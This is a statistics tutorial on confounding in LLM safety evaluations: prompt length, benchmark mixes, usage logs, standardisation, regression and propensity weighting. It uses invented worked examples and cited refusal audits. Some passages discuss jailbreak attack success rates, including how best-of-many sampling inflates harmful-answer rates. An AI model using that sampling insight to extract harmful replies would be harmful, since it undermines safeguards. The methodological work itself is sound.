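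Even when both models receive the same prompts, their scores must also cover the same prompts. Suppose B's input limit is too short for half of the long prompts, and the tester leaves those out of B's score. B's remaining prompts are then easier than A's, and length is a confounder again. The tester can correct this by dropping the same prompts from A's score, though the comparison then applies only to prompts that both models can accept.

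### Scores come from different prompt sets

Analysts often have to compare a score in one company's report with a score in another's. Each tester chooses both a model and a set of prompts, which creates a backdoor path:

model ← tester → prompt length → harmful answer

Al Hasan and Biswas ran all their models on all their benchmarks, so their results reveal how badly such a comparison can go. These are the over-refusal rates of two versions of Llama:

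| Model | BOLD | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.80% | 11.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53% | 3.67% |

If one report gave only Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on BOLD (2.80%) and another gave only Llama-3.1-8B's on OR-Bench (3.67%), the newer model would appear to refuse more harmless prompts, although it refuses far fewer than Llama-3-8B on both benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in prompt length, format and topic at once, so the table can't show which matters most.

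If two models were each tested by a different tester, an analyst comparing the two reports can't adjust for the tester. The analyst can adjust for prompt length if both testers used short and long prompts and published results by length. But this removes the bias from having different testers only if the testers affect scores through length alone, or through other features the analyst has also measured. Testers also choose the judges, the sampling settings and the number of tries allowed, all of which can affect scores.

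The refusal rates in *Beam Model Technical Report* and an earlier study of WildChat don't establish that Beam refuses more often than the ChatGPT models that wrote the WildChat replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies it sampled, while Beam's rate was 2.3%, but the methods differed. The earlier study sampled turns from conversations, including some in which users had given feedback, and found refusals by grouping similar replies. Beam's developers used only first messages and a language model as judge. Any of these differences could account for a gap of a point or two.

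### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues call their two conditions for comparing attack success rates *conceptual coherence* (comparable estimands) and *measurement validity* (accurate scores).

Their comparison of one try with the best of 392 fails on conceptual coherence. Let p(P) be the chance that a single reply to prompt P is harmful. The two estimands are

one try: E[p(P)]

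best of K tries: E[1 − (1 − p(P))^K]

where E is the average over prompts. The second quantity depends on how the risk is spread across prompts as well as on its average. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of complying with every prompt, while another has a 40% chance on half the prompts and no chance on the rest. Both score 20% with one try. With 49 tries, the first scores nearly 100% and the second 50%.

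The same mechanism explains why sampling with more randomness raised only the best-of-many rate in their experiment. The added randomness gave a small chance of a harmful reply to many prompts that previously had almost none.

Chouldechova and colleagues also question a large study that gave each of 17 attacks about 50 tries per prompt but gave the baseline, the plain prompts, only one. When they gave the plain prompts 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that the study reported for its best attack on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60%, which suggests that much of their apparent success came from the number of tries.

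Measurement validity can fail even with identical prompts and equal numbers of tries. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, a judge reports on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it labels harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's replies are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system.

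The two conditions are sufficient, but a comparison can sometimes be useful without the second. If a judge has the same error rates for both models and flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, its errors shrink the measured gap between the models but don't change which one scores as safer. A tester who only wants to know which model is safer could still use that judge. Different numbers of tries are harder to justify, and adjusting for prompt length doesn't correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues add that published papers often leave the definition of success unclear, and that testers usually can't fix a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records.

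### Usage logs

In ordinary use, people choose both the model and the prompt, usually with a task in mind:

model ← task → prompt length → harmful answer

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to several hundred models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens for Anthropic's Claude models, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens and averaged three to four times the length of general prompts. A raw comparison of refusals between Claude and DeepSeek on this service would therefore compare long requests about code with shorter fiction and conversation.

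These shares probably exaggerate the difference in the number of requests, because one long coding request contains as many tokens as dozens of short chats. The categories are also rough, because an automatic classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts and read at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Still, differences this large are unlikely to be an artefact. About 15% of the roleplay tokens fell under adult content, which many models refuse, so topic and length might bias the comparison in opposite directions. If these biases partly cancel, adjusting for length alone could make the estimate worse.

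A router, a program that picks a model for each request, can also confound a comparison. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. If the router sends harder requests to a larger model, the larger model looks worse in the log than it is. They treat the prompt as the confounder and consider it an open question whether the prompt and the other logged information are enough to correct for the confounding.

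If a router reads only the prompt and the log stores that prompt in full, the router's choice of model should be easier to correct for than a user's, because the analyst has everything that influenced it. But a fixed rule may send all similar prompts to the same model, leaving no comparable prompts for the others, so a router that occasionally picks at random would be much more useful.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how much prompt content can distort a comparison based on real logs. Kireyev tests whether refusals drive users away from 15 models, so the treatment is the refusal rather than the model, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. For Koala-13b, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After Kireyev adjusted for a numerical representation of the prompt's content and a score for how risky it was, the difference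 shrank to 3 points, with a 95% interval from a 6.4-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. Most of the raw gap arose because refusals were concentrated among risky prompts, and users who sent them were less likely to continue anyway.

For three early versions of GPT-4, the adjustment made much less difference, so the amount of confounding in one model's log is a poor guide to the amount in another's. Results also vary with the population. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points of continued use per refusal in general WildChat traffic, but 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky prompts, so Kireyev warns against combining results from different pools into a single ranking of models.

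Some confounders never reach the log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a case in which an unrecorded state of the user affects both the choice of model and the score:

model ← user state → score

A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. Comparing prompts of equal length would not remove this bias. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, a small experiment that assigns models at random and a replay of stored prompts through every model are together enough to recover each model's average score without the log data. The log data can then improve only the precision of the estimate. In their test with 48 news articles, 20 models and simulated users, log data helped when there were 20 randomised ratings but not when there were 200.

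Refusals are easier to handle than user ratings. If a judge sees only the text, a user's tastes can affect the label only through what the user wrote. For a single-turn conversation with known settings, adjusting for the full prompt would then remove confounding by the user's tastes. But length, format and topic summarize that prompt only crudely. Of two long medical questions in the same format, one may ask how to treat an overdose and the other how to cause one. Longer conversations are harder to handle because earlier replies influence what the user writes next, and the proof by Jin and Syrgkanis covers only single-round use.

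### The treatment is itself a prompt feature

Some studies keep the model fixed and ask whether it refuses more when a prompt mentions one religion instead of another, or concerns medicine instead of law. The group or topic is then the treatment. Giving every model the same prompts provides no protection here, because prompts about different topics may also differ in length and tone. In a benchmark, those differences often come from the way its creators collected the prompts:

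group mentioned ← source of prompts → toxicity and length → refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas adjust for one of these features, toxicity. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group that appears mostly in toxic prompts will have a high refusal rate even if the mention of the group makes no difference. For each group g, they calculate

adjusted refusal rate = Σ Pr(refusal | g, t) × Pr(t)

The sum is over the two values of t, harmless and toxic, and Pr(t) is the share of prompts with each value in the whole benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 50% of toxic ones, regardless of which group they mention. A group with 80% toxic prompts has a raw refusal rate of 42%, and one with 20% toxic prompts has a rate of 18%. If half of the benchmark's prompts are toxic, both groups have an adjusted rate of 30%.

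In the real data, the adjustment changed a group's refusal rate by up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model. These changes are small compared with some differences between groups. On harmless prompts alone, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latino people. The mix of harmless and toxic prompts can't explain that gap, but length or wording still could, because the formula has no term for either.

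Length doesn't always play the part of a confounder in such studies. People asking medical questions may write more because they have symptoms to describe, which makes length a mediator:

topic → prompt length → refusal

An analyst who wants to know how often models refuse people with medical questions should not adjust for length. To find out whether medical subject matter itself triggers refusals, the analyst has to separate its effect from that of length, for example by comparing medical and legal questions of equal length. That comparison requires further assumptions, because short medical questions may be unusual in other ways.

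An early study of code generation shows how easily the two roles are confused. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code*, tested two ways of asking ChatGPT to complete Python functions and measured how closely its code resembled the original. After adjustment for prompt size and other features, one method lowered the similarity by 5.1 points out of 100 compared with a plain instruction, and the other raised it by 3.3. Yet the same paper omits prompt size from a table of confounders, with a note explaining that it depends on the treatment.

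The more successful method added a description of the function, which made the prompt longer. Prompt length is therefore a mediator, and adjusting for it can remove part of the method's effect. The length of the function itself doesn't depend on how the request is phrased, and it was already balanced if every method received the same functions. The adjustment made little difference in this study. The raw average similarities were 40 for the plain instruction and 35 and 43 for the two methods, and the raw differences of −5 and +3 points are close to the adjusted ones.

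### What "the model" includes

A model can also include features beyond its core weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a default system prompt may add instructions, so two models can process different text when a user asks them the same question. The provider may also run a filter that blocks certain requests or replies.

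A company choosing between A and B as sold wants to know the effect of the whole release. The template is one of the routes by which the release affects refusals:

release → chat template → refusal

The template is a mediator here, so the company should test each model with its own template. Using the same template for both would mean testing a product that nobody offers.

A researcher may instead want to know whether the safety training in B's weights made it more cautious. The weights are now the treatment, and the diagram becomes

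weights ← release → chat template → refusal

The template has become a confounder because the release determines both the weights and the template. Usage logs are little help in separating their effects if each set of weights always comes with its own template. The researcher would have to run both sets of weights with both templates. Even then, a model may behave oddly in a template it never saw in training, and a shared template could favour the model it was designed for, so it would be wise to report all four combinations.

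Al Hasan and Biswas tested each model with its own template where it had one, so they mostly compared models as released. The score of a model without a template also reflects the standard one they chose as a substitute.

Whether to count refusals from a provider's filter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Li and colleagues excluded them because they contained no explanation written by the model, which was sensible for a study of how models refuse. A company buying access to the service would want to count them, since a blocked request produces no harmful answer. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 200 harmful prompts and the model complies with 16 of the other 160. The harmful compliance rate is 8% for the service as a whole and 10% on the prompts that reached the model. If a competitor's filter blocks different prompts, excluding blocked requests also means that the two scores cover different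 prompts, even though the tester sent the same ones to both services.

Settings can also vary within a single log. For the WildChat data, Kireyev matched exact version names and confirmed that nearly all conversations used the same temperature. In the other source, LMSYS-Chat-1M, users could change the temperature, but their choices weren't recorded. A model's refusal rate in that log is an average over the settings its users chose. If one model's users preferred higher temperatures than another's, the comparison would mix the effects of temperature and model.

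## Stratifying, standardising and regression

In the invented data, model B gave harmful answers to 20% of its prompts and model A to 10%, although B had the lower rate at each prompt length. If length is the only confounder, the analyst can correct the comparison with simple arithmetic. Stratifying means calculating each model's rate separately for short and long prompts. The analyst can then standardise by averaging each model's rates over the same mix of lengths.

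*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an early use of standardisation in a dispute about English death rates. In December 1843, Chadwick proposed judging a district's health by its average age at death. Four weeks later, the actuary Neison objected that some districts had older residents, and recalculated what each district's average would have been with London's age structure.

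### The adjustment formula

Let M be the model that answered a prompt, Y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and Z be the features to adjust for. Pearl's notation P(Y | do(M = m)) means the distribution of outcomes if every prompt in the population went to model m, which is the distribution of the potential outcome Y(m). The three conditions for using a log turn it into something the analyst can calculate:

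P(Y(m) = 1) = Σ P(Y(m) = 1 | Z = z) P(Z = z)

= Σ P(Y(m) = 1 | M = m, Z = z) P(Z = z)

= Σ P(Y = 1 | M = m, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The first line splits the population by z, which is always allowed. The second requires no unmeasured confounding, so that the prompts that went to model m can stand in for the others with the same z. It also needs overlap, since otherwise some groups contain no prompts that went to m. The third line requires a well-defined treatment. Everything in it is observable, and it is usually written

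P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σ P(Y | M = m, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The raw rate differs only in its last term:

P(Y | M = m) = Σ P(Y | M = m, Z = z) P(Z = z | M = m)

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the raw and adjusted comparisons average the same rates, but the raw comparison averages each model's rates over a different distribution of prompt features.

The two models' prompts together contain 1,000 short and 1,000 long ones, so each length gets a weight of one half:

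A: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

B: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 24% = 14%

The difference between B and A moves from +10 points to −3.5.

### The choice of population

Nothing obliges the analyst to use equal shares. P(Z = z) describes the population that the answer is about, and other populations give other answers:

| Population | Share of short prompts | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
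| Mostly short chats | 90% | 7.5% | 6% | −1.5 |
| A's own prompts | 80% | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| Both models' prompts | 50% | 17.5% | 14% | −3.5 |
| B's own prompts | 20% | 25% | 20% | −5 |

B's rate is four fifths of A's at both lengths, and therefore in every row. Length modifies the effect measured as a difference but not as a ratio, so a report that gives only one of them can mislead readers.

The last row is what epidemiologists call indirect standardisation. B gave 200 harmful answers. A's rates applied to B's prompts would have produced 250, so the ratio is 0.8. The method is convenient for two models but awkward for several, because each model's ratio is then based on its own users' prompts. Keiding and Clayton note that Yule criticised the method for this in 1934. A ranking of five models should standardise all five to one population.

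The choice can also reverse a ranking. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Falcon-3-7B refused 9.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and Llama-3-8B refused 11.1%. On the safe prompts in XSTest, Falcon refused 8.9% and Llama 4.2%. Both models answered the same prompts, so this isn't confounding. If more than about 26% of the harmless prompts in some population resemble XSTest's and the rest resemble OR-Bench's, Llama refuses less often there; otherwise Falcon does. (XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so the 26% is rough.)

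Cao and colleagues had to make the same choice when they applied the formula to prompt wording, and they gave all phrasings equal weight. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 types of fact. The most common ranking appeared in 5.5% of the runs with randomly chosen wording and in 68.5% after the adjustment. But averaging over several phrasings would make a ranking more stable even if the weights were badly wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that equal weights match the way people ask questions.

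A company choosing a model should probably use the mix of prompts it expects from its own users. The mix in a pooled log depends largely on who happened to use which model. Publishing the rates for each group, as well as the average, lets readers apply their own weights.

### The Refusal-Compliance audit

When Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted refusal rates for toxicity alone, they used the same formula to compare demographic groups, not models. They report Δ, a group's raw refusal rate minus its adjusted one. A little algebra shows what determines it:

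Δ = (toxic share in the group − toxic share overall) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

Both refusal rates are for prompts about that group, so Δ is the size of the correction for an unusual mix of prompts, not the gap in refusal rates between groups.

For Llama-3-8B, Δ is highest, at 1.16 points, for prompts about people with physical disabilities and lowest, at −0.96, for prompts about women. The caption of the table listing these values describes positive ones as over-protection of a group, which seems to be a mistake. A model that treated all groups identically would still have a positive Δ for any group with more toxic prompts than average if it refused toxic prompts more often than non-toxic ones. A model could also refuse prompts about one group twice as often as prompts about another while Δ was zero for both. The main text correctly explains the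 values as an effect of the mix of prompts.

The corrections are small largely because ToxiGen, the benchmark behind that table, is almost evenly split between toxic prompts (125,672) and harmless ones (125,279). If a model refuses toxic prompts 40 points more often than harmless ones, a group whose prompts are 53% toxic has a Δ of only about 1.2 points. The 2.16 points reported for Teuken in the text exceed its highest value in the table, 0.88, so the larger figure may come from another benchmark or from the second judge.

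Adjusting for only one feature can give the wrong answer. Keiding and Clayton retell an example that Westergaard published in 1882, about Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. There were 341 deaths among the doctors, while national death rates by age implied 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But death rates were much higher in Copenhagen than in the countryside, and many doctors worked there. Rates by age and district implied 392 deaths, so the doctors were healthier than their neighbours. Leaving prompt length out of the audit's adjustment could mislead in the same way as leaving out district did for the doctors.

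Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division stopped changing the result. This soon becomes impractical. Three bands of length, two formats and 14 topics make 84 groups, or 168 once each is split between two models. A log of 2,000 prompts would average about 12 per group, and at a harm rate of 5%, most groups would contain one harmful answer or none.

### The regression version

Regression avoids this problem by assuming that the rates follow a pattern, so prompts in one group provide information about the rates in another. This method, called outcome regression or g-computation, has three steps.

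First, the analyst fits a model of the outcome to the log. For the invented data, a logistic regression would be

log-odds of a harmful answer = β₀ + β₁B + β₂Long + β₃(B × Long)

B is 1 if model B answered and 0 if A did, and Long is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and modelling it keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The product B × Long is an *interaction*, which lets the effect of length differ between the models. A real analysis would add terms for format and topic, and their products with B. The estimated coefficients here are −2.94, −0.23, 2.10 and −0.07.

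Next, the analyst predicts every prompt's outcome twice, once with B set to 0 and once with B set to 1, regardless of which model answered it. Each short prompt gets predictions of 5% under A and 4% under B, and each long prompt gets 30% and 24%.

Finally, the analyst averages the 2,000 predictions for each model, which gives 17.5% and 14% again. The regression matches the hand calculation exactly because its four coefficients can reproduce any four rates. For a population with 90% short prompts, the analyst would average over prompts with that mix instead.

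Hernán and Robins use standardisation to estimate how much weight people gain when they quit smoking. Their data cover 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, and they adjust for nine features such as age, sex and years of smoking. These features may have millions of combinations, too many to stratify by. On average, quitters gained 2.5 kg more than the others. After standardisation, the estimated effect was 3.5 kg, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 4.5.

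### What a missing interaction does

*Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R and Python code* (2020) notes that ordinary regression adjustment assumes a constant effect across all levels of the confounders. Since many of the prompt features discussed earlier help one model and hurt another, that assumption is risky here. Leaving out the interaction hardly matters in the data used so far, because the two odds ratios are similar. It matters a great deal in this second invented log:

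| Prompt length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Long | 10 of 50 (20%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |

With equal shares of short and long prompts, the rates should be 15% for A and 18% for B. A logistic regression without the interaction, followed by the same prediction and averaging, gives 21% for A and 18% for B, and so picks the wrong model as safer.

The error comes from A's long prompts. There are only 50 of them, so the regression's estimate for long prompts is based mostly on B's results, and its estimate of the difference between the models is based mostly on short prompts, where B does better. It therefore predicts that A would give harmful answers to 33% of long prompts, but the observed rate is 20%.

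The advice for medical trials is less strict. *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials* (2023) recommends a logistic regression without interactions, because standardising its predictions is robust even if the regression is wrong. But randomisation already gives the treatment groups similar features, so a bad regression distorts the result little. Usage logs aren't randomised, so the comparison relies on the regression to correct for differences in features between groups.

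The simplest safeguard is to fit a separate regression to each model's prompts, which automatically includes every interaction between the model and the prompt characteristics in the regression. This needs enough prompts from each model. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls sensitivity to the choice of regression the biggest problem with the whole approach, and warns that researchers can try many versions and report the one they like. An analyst should therefore choose the regression before seeing which model comes out ahead.

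### Why an odds ratio is a different quantity

Many papers fit the regression and report only an odds ratio, the exponential of a coefficient. An odds ratio doesn't show how many percentage points a rate changed. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses logistic regression to relate refusals by Claude and ChatGPT to the relationship and behaviour in each request. Moving from the baseline relationship to another multiplied the odds of a refusal by 37 for Claude and by 5 for ChatGPT, so the effect on Claude looks seven times as large.

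Under the published coefficients, however, Claude's predicted refusal rate for the baseline behaviour rises from 0.1% to 4.4% (4.3 points), and ChatGPT's rises from 0.9% to 4.4% (3.5 points). For a second type of behaviour, the same odds ratio of 37 raises Claude's predicted rate from 0.9% to 25%. The interval around that odds ratio is wide, from 5 to 275.

An extreme coefficient gives almost no information about the size of a difference between models. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, two Qwen2.5 models have coefficients of −19.34 relative to Llama-2-13B, which means their odds of refusing are about 250 million times lower. A value like that usually means that a model refused almost nothing, so lowering its coefficient further would barely change the fit.

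Even without confounding, two groups can have the same odds ratio while the odds ratio for the groups combined is different. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), a treatment raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 83% in one group and from 91% to 98% in another. The odds ratio is 5 in both. Averaged over equal numbers from each group, the chances are 70.5% and 90.7%, and the odds ratio is 4.1. This property, called *noncollapsibility*, arises because averaging probabilities doesn't average odds ratios. Differences and ratios of probabilities don't have it.

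An analyst who sees an odds ratio move from 4.1 to 5 after adding prompt length therefore can't conclude that length was a confounder. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) attributes such changes to a combination of confounding, effect modification and noncollapsibility. This also undermines Westergaard's rule of dividing until the result stops changing, at least for odds ratios. But noncollapsibility only moves an odds ratio towards 1, never past it. In the original invented data, adjustment changes the odds ratio for B against A from 2.25 to 0.77, so noncollapsibility can't explain the reversal.

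### Entering length into the regression

The invented data have only two lengths, whereas real prompts range from a few tokens to hundreds of thousands. If the regression uses the raw token count, each extra token multiplies the odds by the same factor. If 1,000 extra tokens double the odds, then 200,000 extra tokens multiply them by an absurd 2 to the power of 200. The logarithm of the count is usually better, because each doubling of length then has the same effect. With either version, the predicted rate can still only rise or only fall as length increases.

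Hernán and Robins add squared terms for features such as age and weight, which allows the curve to turn once. Sorting prompts into bins makes no assumption about the curve's overall shape, but it treats all prompts within a bin as equally long. If one bin runs from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens and B receives the longest prompts in it, some of the confounding remains. Splines are smoother than bins. They join several short curves at chosen lengths, so the shape among short prompts barely constrains the shape among long ones. For a log of several thousand prompts, a spline on the logarithm of length, with three to five joins, is a sensible default.

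However the analyst codes prompt length, the regression should include its interaction with the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two training runs for a model meant to refuse political prompts, one of which controlled the lengths of the training prompts. That run refused more political prompts in every length bin, but the difference was largest for short prompts and narrowed above 15 words. A single coefficient for the difference between the runs would not have shown this variation.

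The analyst also needs one measure of length for all models. Models split text into tokens differently, so a count from each model's own system depends partly on which model answered, and Z must not contain anything the treatment affects. Counting words, or using one model's tokens throughout, solves this. (Response length is a separate problem, because the model itself produces it.)

### Standard errors for families of prompts

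For the original invented data, the standardised difference of −3.5 points has a 95% interval from −7.3 to +0.3. This interval excludes the raw gap of +10 but includes zero, so the data don't quite establish that B is safer. Adjustment raised the standard error from 1.6 points to 2.0, mainly because A's 200 long prompts now determine half of its score.

Even that interval is too narrow if the prompts come in families, such as one harmful request written in five ways. A model that complies with one version will probably comply with the others, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for an average score:

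clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of prompts, sᵢ is the score on prompt i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts in the same family. When scores within families tend to rise and fall together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. The correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, 1.88 on MGSM and 3.05 on DROP. MGSM most resembles a family of reworded prompts, since it contains 250 maths questions translated into several languages. If clustering among the invented prompts increased the standard error by the same factor as on MGSM, the interval would run from −10.7 to +3.7 points.

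A standardised difference is more complicated than an average, so analysts usually compute its interval with a bootstrap. They draw families at random from the data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. They then refit the regression, predict and average again, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free tool that resamples whole clusters in this way for ordinary scores, but a standardised difference also requires refitting the regression on each resample. In a usage log, all of one user's prompts should normally count as a family too. The bootstrap deserves less trust when there are few families. *Causal inference methods for small non-randomized studies* (2020) uses it for g-computation but leaves a detailed study of its small-sample performance to future research.

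### Empty cells

Now suppose that a router had sent every long prompt to B, so that A's 200 long prompts never existed. The stratified calculation stops, because A has no rate for long prompts. A logistic regression without the interaction carries on. It takes A's odds on short prompts and multiplies them by the factor by which length raises B's odds:

(5/95) × (24/76) ÷ (4/96) ≈ 0.40, or a rate of 28.5%

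The regression then estimates that B is 2.8 points safer than A with equal shares of each length, and nothing in the output shows that A was never tested on long prompts. The estimate of 28.5% for A on long prompts happens to be close to the real rate of 30%, but it would be the same if the real rate were 3%, in which case B would be 10 points worse. Adding the interaction doesn't help, because the data can't determine it. Many programs drop the term and continue, sometimes with a brief message.

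Hernán and Robins distinguish gaps that arise by chance from gaps that are built in. Their smoking data included four white women aged 66, none of whom had quit, but some women aged 65 and 69 had, so it is reasonable to fill the gap using neighbouring ages. In a study of workplace chemicals, however, people who are off work are never exposed, so collecting more data cannot fill the gap. A fixed routing rule also creates a built-in gap. A regression can still fill it by extrapolation, but Hernán and Robins warn that the 95% intervals will then contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

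Extrapolating over length is especially dangerous, because a trend can reverse in very long prompts, as Hadeliya and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-nano's refusals.

If a count of prompts by model and feature shows that the system never sends one model a certain kind of prompt, the safest response is to limit the comparison to the kinds of prompts that both models receive. In the invented log with the router in place, the models can be compared only on short prompts, where B's rate is 4% and A's is 5%.

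## Matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation

Standardisation and regression rely on knowing how each model's harm rate varies with the prompt. Matching and weighting rely instead on knowing how prompts came to reach each model. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches, and its results are still valid if only one of them is right.

### The propensity score

The propensity score of a prompt is the probability that model B answered it, given its measured features:

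e(X) = Pr(T = B | X)

In the invented data, B answered 200 of the 1,000 short prompts and 800 of the 1,000 long ones, so the score is 0.2 for a short prompt and 0.8 for a long one.

When length is the only feature, the propensity score e(X) only relabels it. The score is more useful when there are many features, because Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for all of X removes the confounding, adjusting for e(X) alone removes it too. Suppose B answered 60% of the short medical questions and 60% of the long multiple-choice ones, and A answered the rest. An analyst can pool these two kinds of prompts, because A's and B's shares of the pool contain the same mix of them.

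In most logs the propensity scores are unknown, so analysts estimate them, usually with a logistic regression that predicts which model was used from the prompt's features. More elaborate methods don't reliably do better. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025), which covers studies of patient records, cites a comparison in which deep-learning models did not consistently balance patients' features better than logistic regression.

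There is no need to predict the choice of model as accurately as possible. For example, a user's web browser might predict which model they use but have no bearing on refusals. Adding it would make the estimate noisier without removing any bias.

### Inverse weighting

Inverse-probability weighting divides each result by the chance that the prompt would reach the model that actually answered it. A long prompt had a 0.2 chance of going to A, so each of A's long prompts counts five times, once for itself and four times for long prompts that went to B. With n prompts in the whole log, the estimates are

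rate under A = (1/n) Σ Y / (1 − e(X)), summed over A's prompts

rate under B = (1/n) Σ Y / e(X), summed over B's prompts

For the invented data, this gives

A: (40/0.8 + 60/0.2) / 2,000 = 350 / 2,000 = 17.5%

B: (8/0.2 + 192/0.8) / 2,000 = 280 / 2,000 = 14%

These are the figures that standardising gave, and they need the same three conditions.

The denominator is easy to get wrong. The formula in *A Tutorial on Doubly Robust Learning for Causal Inference* (Hlynsson, 2024) divides each sum by the number of units that received that treatment. Here that number is 1,000, which would double both rates and the difference between them. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is 2,000 for each model here, is safer because it keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100% even when the propensity scores are wrong.

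Other weights produce estimates for other populations. The choice of weights matters more in the second invented log, where A answered 500 short prompts and 50 long ones, and B answered 500 short and 950 long. The propensity score, here the probability that B answered the prompt, is 0.5 for short prompts and 0.95 for long ones.

| Population | Weight on A's prompts | Weight on B's prompts | Model A | Model B |
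|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1/(1 − e) | 1/e | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| B's own prompts | e/(1 − e) | 1 | 16.6% | 21.7% |
| Overlap | e | 1 − e | 11.6% | 9.8% |

The last row uses *overlap weights*, which emphasise prompts that could easily have gone to either model. In this log those are mostly short prompts, which make up 84% of the weighted total, so B now looks safer. Overlap weights are popular because they never become extreme, but the population they compare the models on depends on how the log's prompts were split between the models, rather than on the analyst's choice.

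*Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), a study of students' coursework, reports both kinds of estimate and notes that a difference between them does not by itself show that the effect varies. The estimates can also differ because the two methods make different assumptions and the weights may be more stable in one than in the other. In the invented log, the effect does vary, because B does better on short prompts and worse on long ones.

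### Checking the balance

Successful weighting should give the two models' prompts similar features. Analysts usually check this with the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two models' averages for a feature, divided by that feature's standard deviation. As a common rule of thumb, they accept values below 0.1. In the first invented log, 80% of B's prompts are long and 20% of A's are. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the standardised difference is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After weighting, half of each model's prompts are long and the difference is zero.

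*AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of chatbots and delusional language, grouped Reddit users from delusion-related communities with similar users from other communities. It treated smaller standardised differences as a sign of better matching.

Two sets of prompts can have similar averages but different distributions. If A's prompts are all 5,000 words long and B's are half very short and half 10,000 words, the average lengths are about equal, but the comparison is still poor. Checking the share of prompts in each length band as well is sensible. The check doesn't use the outcome, so an analyst can keep improving the propensity model without knowing which AI model each change favours.

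Weighting changes little when the prompts are already similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of models, and found that votes between two versions of the same model are more lopsided than their results against other opponents imply. To check whether prompts were responsible, it sorted them into 24 groups by difficulty, language, conversation turn and whether they involved code. It then weighted each pair's votes to match the mix of prompts that unrelated pairs received. After weighting, the effect was a factor of 1.37, and it lay between 1.31 and 1.44 across several subsets of the data.

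Good balance on measured features can still leave a large bias. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) edited a step in arithmetic tasks whose true answers they could calculate, then checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. Testing only on tasks the model had first solved correctly, as some researchers do, raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 points. Solved tasks being easier, as measured by the number of operations, accounted for only 43% of that gap. Balancing the solved tasks against all tasks on the number of operations would probably have left much of the bias.

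### Matching

In matching, the analyst pairs each prompt that B answered with a prompt of similar propensity score that A answered, then compares A and B across the pairs. *Optimal matching* chooses all the pairs together to minimize the total difference in propensity scores. *Caliper matching* pairs prompts only if their propensity scores are within a set distance of each other, and drops prompts that have no match.

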